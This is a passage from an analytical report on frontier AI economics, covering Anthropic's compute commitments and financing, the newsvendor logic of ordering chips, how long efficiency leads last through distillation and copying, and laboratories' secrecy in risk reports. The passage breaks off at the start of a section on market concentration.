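The compute bill rose by almost 80 percent in three months, while revenue rose by 47 percent. About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute that Anthropic had bought under short-term commitments. The company hasn't published the premium it paid, but if short-term compute cost just 13 percent more than the long-term kind, the difference would equal the whole operating loss. (Anthropic also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them it would have made an operating profit.)

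Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of infrastructure its "compute efficiency", which differs from the capability or useful output a laboratory gets from its chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the figure rose from below 0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 two quarters later, then fell to 1.71. Most of the movement must reflect demand, prices and the terms on which the company bought its chips, since its software surely didn't become three times as efficient in six months and then get worse.

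The division between serving and research is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. The total of $12.1 billion is too high, because Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and apparently less than its revenue of $4.7 billion in the first, or at most $10.3 billion. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than compute, such as salaries. Epoch AI, working from press reports of the company's accounts, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025.

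### Ordering years ahead

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Over five years, running costs are only about a tenth of the total, so an owner saves very little by switching off an idle data centre. Owners therefore want take-or-pay contracts, which require tenants to pay whether or not they use the space.

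Anthropic has signed many long contracts, and its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Compute contracts without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion. About $213.8 billion of the total has exit rights or depends on conditions not yet met, so Anthropic may not have to pay all of it.

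A laboratory's revenue and its lead over rivals can change a great deal before its chips arrive. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and suppliers will still be delivering equipment for the plan in mid-2027. By the end of October 2026, its revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months.

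The laboratories' spending forecasts have changed within months. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on compute through 2030, and by September it expected to spend about $750 billion, according to a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). Anthropic told investors in late 2025 that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. Within eleven months it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion, though over a longer period.

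In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold that year but was growing at a pace that could make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes in an earlier post in *AI*. The company was short of chips as a result. Growth then slowed, and the run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, nine times that of December 2025. The original plan may prove about right for the whole year and wrong only about the timing. Ordering chips in May for eightyfold growth would have been a far worse mistake than planning for tenfold growth.

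### What a wrong order costs

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 blocks of compute to serve its customers. It expects demand to triple in two years, so it orders 300. Each block costs $100 million a year, whether it is used or idle, and each block in use brings in $200 million, which is close to Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute cost in the second quarter of 2026.

| Actual growth | Blocks needed | Compute bill | Revenue | Left after compute | Left if it had ordered correctly | Cost of the error |
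|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 200 | $30 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Threefold | 300 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | 0 |
| Fourfold | 400 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |

Both errors cost $10 billion, but their effects differ. If the laboratory also spends $15 billion a year on research and staff, twofold growth leaves it with a $5 billion loss, which it must cover from savings or new investment. With fourfold growth, it still makes the $15 billion profit it expected, but it misses out on extra profit and has to turn away customers, who may stay with a rival.

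The laboratory can reduce either loss. If it can rent extra blocks at short notice for $150 million each, fourfold growth costs it $5 billion instead of $10 billion. If it can sublet idle blocks for $50 million each, twofold growth also costs it $5 billion. Neither price is dependable, because short-term rents rise when every laboratory is short of chips, and nobody wants to rent the idle blocks when they all have too many.

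Economists know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If the laboratory loses u on each block it failed to order and o on each block it didn't need, it should order enough to cover demand with probability

u ÷ (u + o)

In the example without renting or subletting, u and o are both $100 million, so the laboratory should order enough capacity to have an even chance of meeting all demand. If a block in use brought in $300 million, u would be $200 million and the chance should be two thirds. If a price war cut revenue to $125 million a block, u would be $25 million and the chance should be one fifth. A laboratory that expects its prices to fall should therefore order much more cautiously, even if it is confident about how much people will use its models.

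The laboratory also has to forecast its own efficiency. If demand triples as expected but better software lets each block serve 1.5 times as many customers, the laboratory needs only 200 blocks and has 100 left over, as it would if demand had only doubled. In practice it would use many of those blocks for experiments or training. The table values idle blocks at zero, so its $10 billion loss is an upper limit for a laboratory whose researchers are waiting for chips.

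### What a saving is worth

A 10 percent saving across all uses of compute frees about $4 billion a year for a lab that spends $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is $1 billion a quarter, more than the operating loss in the table of results. If serving takes 40 percent of the budget, as Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies, a 10 percent saving in serving alone frees $1.6 billion a year.

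How much of this saving a laboratory can keep as cash depends on its contracts. Anthropic could give up its most expensive compute first. If short-term compute costs 1.5 times as much as long-term compute, using 10 percent less compute would save nearly $5 billion a year instead of $4 billion. A laboratory with only take-or-pay contracts would save no cash until they ran out, apart from some electricity costs if it pays for its own power. It would have spare chips instead, and would naturally look for a use for them.

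### Why savings turn into more compute

In January 2025 the low stated cost of DeepSeek's V3 led many investors to expect that laboratories would need fewer chips. Amodei argued that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that people were wrongly picturing AI as a product of fixed quality that gets cheaper over time. When a better method shifts the scaling curve, he wrote, companies put the entire saving into training a smarter model because the added capability is worth so much. He said they typically end up spending more on training than before, limited only by how much money they have. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he runs a company that buys a great deal of compute and was arguing for controls on chip exports to China, but laboratories' spending has since risen as he expected.

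The same thing can happen in serving. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because they made it worthwhile to use steam power for many more things. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If use grows as P^(−ε) when the price P falls, total spending changes as P^(1−ε). Halving the price gives:

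| Elasticity (ε) | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 4× | 2× |

If the price halved because each chip now does twice as much work, the last column also gives the change in the number of chips needed. At an elasticity of 1.5, doubling efficiency raises the demand for chips by 40 percent.

Axios reports that the cost of a unit of compute is falling quickly, but total spending is still climbing because use is growing even faster. This is weaker evidence of highly elastic demand than it appears, because models also became much more capable over the same period, and customers would have used better models more even at the old price. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models.

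Competition also pushes laboratories to reinvest their savings, because a laboratory that keeps a saving as profit while its rivals put theirs into better models risks falling behind. When all the laboratories discover similar savings, customers get much of the benefit through lower prices, and each laboratory has to sell more to keep its revenue steady.

Spending could still fall. Some uses have a natural limit. A company that already has a model check every invoice has little reason to check them twice, however cheap checking becomes. If most uses reached such limits faster than people found new uses, elasticity would drop below 1 and better efficiency would reduce the demand for chips. Training budgets would shrink if customers stopped paying much extra for the best model, since each tenfold increase in compute already reduces loss by less than the one before. A laboratory that could no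 longer raise money would have to take its efficiency savings in cash. A legal limit on training would stop laboratories from using a better method to justify a larger run, though they could still spend the savings on research or serving.

In 2026, scarcity mattered more than any of these. A laboratory that has to turn away paying customers can use any compute it saves almost immediately, so it has no reason to reduce its orders.

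### Hedges, and who pays when they fail

Renting saves a laboratory from paying for data centres upfront, but it transfers the risk of weak demand only if the laboratory can end the contract. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is unusually flexible, because Anthropic would owe at most about $3.75 billion after giving its 90 days' notice. But it could also lose all that capacity within three months, perhaps when replacements were hardest to find. Most of its contracts are stricter. Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in deals that Tully counted in the original filing.

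Using several suppliers protects a laboratory against delays and price rises at any one of them, but not against a general fall in demand, because the laboratory would still owe money to all of them. Anthropic has deals with Amazon and Google for 11 gigawatts and with Microsoft for about one, and smaller contracts with Lambda and Nscale, which specialise in renting out AI chips.

A company with too many chips can rent some out. SpaceX has done so on a large scale, with Anthropic and Google as customers, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory that underestimated its needs can therefore rent chips at short notice from one that overestimated, as long as they don't all make the same error.

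Laboratories also buy in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt never greatly exceeds the hardware that secures it. Staging protects the lenders more than Anthropic, which has already agreed to the lease.

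If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The first $30 billion of debt has priority, and Broadcom guarantees up to about $29 billion of it. The other $4.5 billion has neither protection. If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, the priority lenders would get that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the remaining lenders would get nothing. Most of the priority debt pays 5.75 percent interest and the unprotected part pays 8.5 percent, so lenders charge extra for direct exposure to Anthropic, but less extra than one might expect for such a young company.

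The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five separate projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, will rent for Anthropic's use. Google promises to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Despite that promise, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 percent interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

These arrangements spread the risk among companies that would all suffer from the same event. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as second-hand TPUs lost their value and Broadcom's sales dropped. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its promised funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. That money could therefore disappear when Anthropic most needed it. The $42 billion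 of Broadcom notes cover chip rent, and their 9 percent interest compounds instead of requiring cash payments. This helps a company that is growing quickly, but a debt at that rate doubles in about eight years.

The cloud companies are also under financial strain. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on reserves or raise money to keep building at the same pace.

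Anthropic is taking on more of the risk itself. It made capital investments of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, but it now plans to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that other companies run. It expects this to be cheaper than short-term rental, though it will own the surplus if it orders too many.

### Can revenue keep up?

Sceptics have long pointed to the gap between what the industry spends and what it earns. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* compared about $690 billion of planned investment by the largest cloud companies with less than $35 billion of expected 2026 revenue for all specialised AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurum didn't conclude that the investment was a mistake, since cloud companies also build for their own services. The revenue estimate soon proved far too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye,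 2026) put the two leading laboratories' combined revenue run rate at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, while technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

A better version of the sceptics' argument is that Anthropic's costs are firmer than its revenue. The company must pay for its compute for years, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of the $69.8 billion in commitments due in the year from October. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign long contracts with minimum payments. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth rate will decline, and quarterly growth had already fallen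 from 144 to 47 percent.

The revenue Anthropic needs to meet its compute commitments is large but not absurd. After the first twelve months, those commitments come to about $378 billion through 2030, or $116 billion a year. If compute takes 58 percent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $200 billion a year. Starting from a run rate of $81 billion, it would have to grow by a little over 40 percent a year, much more slowly than it has so far. The calculation leaves out the additional compute that Anthropic will surely order if it grows. It also assumes that prices hold up well enough for compute to stay at 58 percent of revenue.

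Anthropic has enough money to absorb a bad year or two. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In November, Anthropic priced its public offering of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That sum and the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit that it had in September would cover about half of its commitments through 2030, even with no revenue.

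OpenAI's plans depend on faster growth. If its $750 billion forecast includes the $50 billion for 2026, it expects to spend an average of $175 billion a year on compute from 2027 to 2030. That is more than four times its revenue run rate in August 2026, and it excludes staff costs. But OpenAI can still cut the spending it hasn't signed contracts for.

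## How long a lead in efficiency lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered chips years ahead, and both will need models that customers still prefer when the chips arrive. A more efficient method can make customers prefer a laboratory's models until its rivals have the same method or one just as good.

### How much developers differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the differences from outside. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this formula:

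ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures what one firm does better than others, and the model effect captures whatever remains.

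The fit gave b = 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50 to 69 percent. The other effects convert to compute multipliers of 10^(effect ÷ b). Shared progress between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024) had an effect of 0.69, or a multiplier of 7.5. Oddly, the middle period's effect was 0.70, so none of the measured progress came after mid-2024.

The developer effects give these multipliers, relative to small developers:

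| Developer | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 60 |
| 01.AI | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 |
| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 |

The 61-fold difference is between Nvidia and a typical small developer, and the ten named firms differ by up to 27-fold. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are barely larger than their standard errors, so these data don't show whether the three are more efficient than small developers. Most of these figures follow from the published coefficients.

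Compute efficiency varies even more between models from the same firm than between most firms. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficiently on hard mathematics problems. Some of this variation is deliberate, since a developer may tune one model for mathematics and another for conversation. But the variation also suggests that firms can't reliably repeat their own best results.

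At the frontier, compute mattered most. Mertens and colleagues split up the scores of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the earlier score and 88 percent of the later one, which they round to 80–90 percent. Between the two models the score rose from 30 to 85 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
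|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 |

By this count, compute accounts for more than 100 percent of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Methods made more difference to small models. The smallest amount of compute used to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold among the large developers, and 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

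### Checking the figures

In this dataset, compute grows about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which is almost certainly an overestimate. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. On H100s at 35 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, such a run would cost about $6.4 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024. The estimate is also over four times Epoch AI's highest for any model, which Our World in Data reports as 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, released a year and a half after GPT-4.5.

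If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Astra, the growth was at most 1,200-fold. The value of b is uncertain too. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the big developers' models, which are the ones nearest the frontier, it fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Compute's share of the gain depends on both numbers:

| Growth in compute | b | Compute's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000-fold | 0.79 | 115% |
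| 1,200-fold | 0.79 | 95% |
| 5,000-fold | 0.47 | 68% |
| 1,200-fold | 0.47 | 56% |

This is rough, because correcting GPT-4.5's compute would also change b. In the last two rows, shared progress accounts for about 31 percent of the gain. Compute is still the largest cause in every row, and it remained so when the researchers dropped all the LifeArchitect estimates. It is safer to say that compute accounts for more than half of the gain than to say 80–90 percent.

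Nvidia and Microsoft are at the top of the efficiency table partly because their small models relied on computation that the formula 6 × N × D doesn't count. The small model at the end of the 50-fold fall is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens. The dataset's figure for Minitron, 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, is what the formula gives for the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 300 times as much computation. Microsoft likewise trained its small Phi models largely on text that bigger models had written.

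The sample is also less varied than one would expect of 809 models, because most of the open models come from a public leaderboard where 770 entries are versions of just 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With those ten included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still more than any other factor.

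### Did methods overtake compute?

Anthropic's account of the following period is very different. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years.

Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient. But McCandlish disclosed the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models while supporting a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and IT之家 reports that he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He is therefore less likely to have understated the compute to avoid regulation.

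Accounting for reinforcement learning removes much of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues' data end just as the gains from reinforcement learning were becoming large, and the formula 6 × N × D leaves out the compute used to produce those gains.

The two sides are also counting different things as compute. Suppose a laboratory runs $100 million of experiments and finds a method with a multiplier of 3. A regression on training compute would attribute the gain to the developer's skill, although the laboratory got it by spending money on chips. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from this kind of spending. So it can be true both that methods drove the progress and that a laboratory without much compute couldn't have found them.

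The two forecasts can't both be true. Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow if training compute stops growing, while Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. Most of the Claude models of 2026 support Kaplan's view on the size of single runs. But they are not evidence that a poorly funded laboratory could compete, because Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

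### How rivals catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a developer that far behind could make up the difference through efficiency. It tested whether a method helps poor laboratories more than rich ones, since a method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

A published method gives little advantage to any one laboratory, because its rivals can use it too. DeepSeek published its attention design and its reinforcement learning method, and a laboratory with ten times as many chips can use both on all of them. Rich laboratories read the academic literature closely for this reason. Releasing a model's weights gives away even more, since anyone can then inspect the design, run the model and train it further.

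Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a much smaller French developer, but others have moved from universities and poorer laboratories to richer laboratories, which pay more. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. On balance, staff moves probably help richer institutions.

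Sometimes a rival can reproduce an advance after learning little more than that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first. Within seven months of DeepMind presenting AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2.

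Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed five months after o1. Anthropic may have taken longer still to get the full benefit. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the writer points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations and reached Anthropic a year later.

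If nostalgebraist is right, the idea gave OpenAI a lead of days or weeks, and the engineering needed to use it at scale gave a lead of about a year over a rival with plenty of compute. But METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, and the public scores are too sparse to rule out this explanation.

Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to use it. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes three months. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year (fivefold from bigger runs, multiplied by threefold from better methods), it nearly doubles in those three months. In practice, the rival also needs time for its own experiments.

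Economists have measured spillovers of this kind in other industries. One study that Epoch AI cites found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10 percent. An effect of that size gives little reason to think copying could replace nine tenths of a compute budget, though the study measured market value rather than capability.

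### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation favours the laboratory that is behind, because that laboratory can learn from a model someone else paid to develop. In the strict sense, distillation means training a smaller model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Most people now use the word more loosely, to mean training on text the teacher has generated.

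DeepSeek tested the looser kind in January 2025. It used 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. At about 5,000 tokens each, that is only 4 billion tokens. The results were:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
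| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored 22 points lower on GPQA, where general knowledge matters more. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

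Epoch AI describes these models as trained on R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary training on written examples in its paper. The difference matters because customers of a closed model can collect its answers but not its full probabilities, and DeepSeek's result shows that the answers are enough for large gains.

Savings across a broad range of skills are smaller and harder to measure. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56 percent of votes. The mini models are worse at recalling facts, though, which votes on short conversations may not reveal.

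Collecting another model's answers to train on is cheap. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and said that MiniMax had gathered over 10 million exchanges. If each exchange were 10,000 tokens long, 10 million of them would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million.

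Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A distilled model may do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, and its developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task. A rich laboratory can also keep its best models from rivals. Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 scored 6.9 points above the best Claude model on sale, and nobody outside the company could train on its answers.

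Rich laboratories also distil, using larger teacher models and full access to the teachers' output probabilities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this explains most of the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model of a given quality. A lead in serving costs is hard to keep partly because every developer has some model to distil from.

### What DeepSeek-R1 matched

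DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI first showed o1. DeepSeek's report compared the two:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was slightly behind in science and far behind in factual knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect from a good copy of o1's reasoning method applied to a smaller base model.

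Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The tenfold saving is uncertain because the figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later stages of training. R1's later stages were certainly cheap. DeepSeek reported in September 2025 that they took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is a twentieth of the chip-hours it used to train V3, the model R1 was built on.

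When R1 caught up with o1, OpenAI was already replacing o1. A month earlier it had announced o3, which scored 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond and used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1. A cheap new method is easiest to copy when it first appears, because nobody has yet spent much on it. As OpenAI scaled the method up, its larger supply of chips became an advantage again. Investors nevertheless took R1 as a sign that leads in AI no longer lasted, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

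DeepSeek didn't keep its advantage for long either. It published its method and weights, and other Chinese developers followed its example. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models with the release of ERNIE 4.5. R1 changed what a small developer could offer, but by Epoch AI's measure the gap between Chinese models and the frontier stayed about the same.

### Months behind

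A developer with a fixed fraction of the frontier's effective compute stays a fixed number of months behind:

lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth at the frontier)

At fifteenfold growth a year, a tenfold gap amounts to a lag of about 10 months. If distillation narrows the gap by a factor of 3, the lag falls to about 5 months. This would explain why poor laboratories can trail the frontier for years without catching up or falling far behind. Both inputs are uncertain, and at eightfold growth the tenfold gap would mean a lag of 13 months.

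Reports from 2026 suggest both longer and shorter leads than these figures. Early in the year, Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might actually be widening. In July, Gryc (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* that two new Chinese models were allegedly close to Claude Fable 5, which was only a month old. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 three days later, with the weights to follow. Gryc considers this more important than R1 because several developers caught up at once.

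A lag of one month is hard to believe, because "allegedly close" isn't a measurement and Anthropic had reached Fable 5's pretraining loss by April, with Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models on tests of cyber skills. The two figures may differ partly because developers choose which tests to announce, and because a distilled model does best on tests like the ones its developer trained for.

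Having more money doesn't guarantee a lead over these developers. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon's new open model, Ergo, passed 65 percent of the tasks in the company's coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, although Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of its compute, but Moonshot's experience with methods surely helped too.

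All these lags are between public models, so they understate the research lead of a laboratory that uses its best models internally for months before selling them.

### Secrecy

A laboratory can slow most of these leaks by saying less. Laboratories usually withhold their training compute and losses for competitive reasons, and in 2026 some also limited what independent evaluators could publish. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

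Anthropic's concern is reasonable. If a rival can rebuild a reasoning model in two weeks from an announcement, a list of the parts of training that had improved most would be very valuable, because competitors could use it to decide where to focus their experiments.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI. According to the proposal, developers could safely publish their algorithms as long as inspectors watched every cluster big enough to use them. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, 10,000 H100s could train one in about 11 months, and publishing the methods would help people whom no inspector is watching.

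Secrecy keeps outside scientists from settling how much of AI progress comes from compute, which governments need to know before they decide what to regulate. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues had to use a website's guess, which was probably wrong by a factor of four or more. Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow AI research down, and thinks Congress should obtain the full report.

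The public can also get a different impression than the evaluators do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

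The difference mattered because Anthropic had tied an early warning threshold to this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Nobody could have reached that view from the public report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the earlier risk report from February 2026, mentions five passages that were also left out of the public version.

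Some information is much less damaging for a laboratory to share than the rest. From a loss curve or an overall speed-up, rivals can learn how far ahead a company is, but not how it got there. thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that publishing the company's losses gives competitors a clearer picture, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. McCandlish accepted a similar disadvantage when he disclosed Anthropic's training compute. The wording of the August risk report looks hard to defend on competitive grounds, since a rival would learn almost nothing useful from "about 2" beyond what it would learn from "not yet 2".

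Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could check its claims without publishing details of its methods that would help rivals. But the public would have to trust their conclusions, and other scientists couldn't reproduce them.

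## Whether dependence on compute concentrates the field

A leading laboratory's rivals learn its methods within a year or two, without gaining access to its chips. If rivals can copy everything except the compute budget, the firms with the largest budgets might eventually be the only ones able to compete.

### A large bill before the first sale

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the costs that push the market toward concentration. A developer pays for pretraining before it sells anything, and pays the same amount however many customers it gets. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine is another, much smaller fixed cost. After that, each answer costs little. A firm with more customers therefore has a lower average cost, and it can spread its fixed costs further by selling the same model to programmers, travel agents and hospitals.

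A better model brings in more customers, whose money helps buy the compute for a still better model, but diminishing returns weaken this loop. If one laboratory has twice its rival's revenue and both spend the same share on training, its reducible loss will be only about 10 percent lower under the 2022 scaling law. The gap between them then widens only if that small difference brings in more than twice the rival's revenue.

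Korinek and Vipra's argument also depends on answers being cheap to supply. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or 60 percent, on serving customers, far more than a software company spends on supplying extra copies. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion of about $16.3 billion, or 15 percent. These figures come from different accounts and may not cover quite the same costs, but a change this large suggests that the argument applies better now than when they made it.

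### One firm, a few or many

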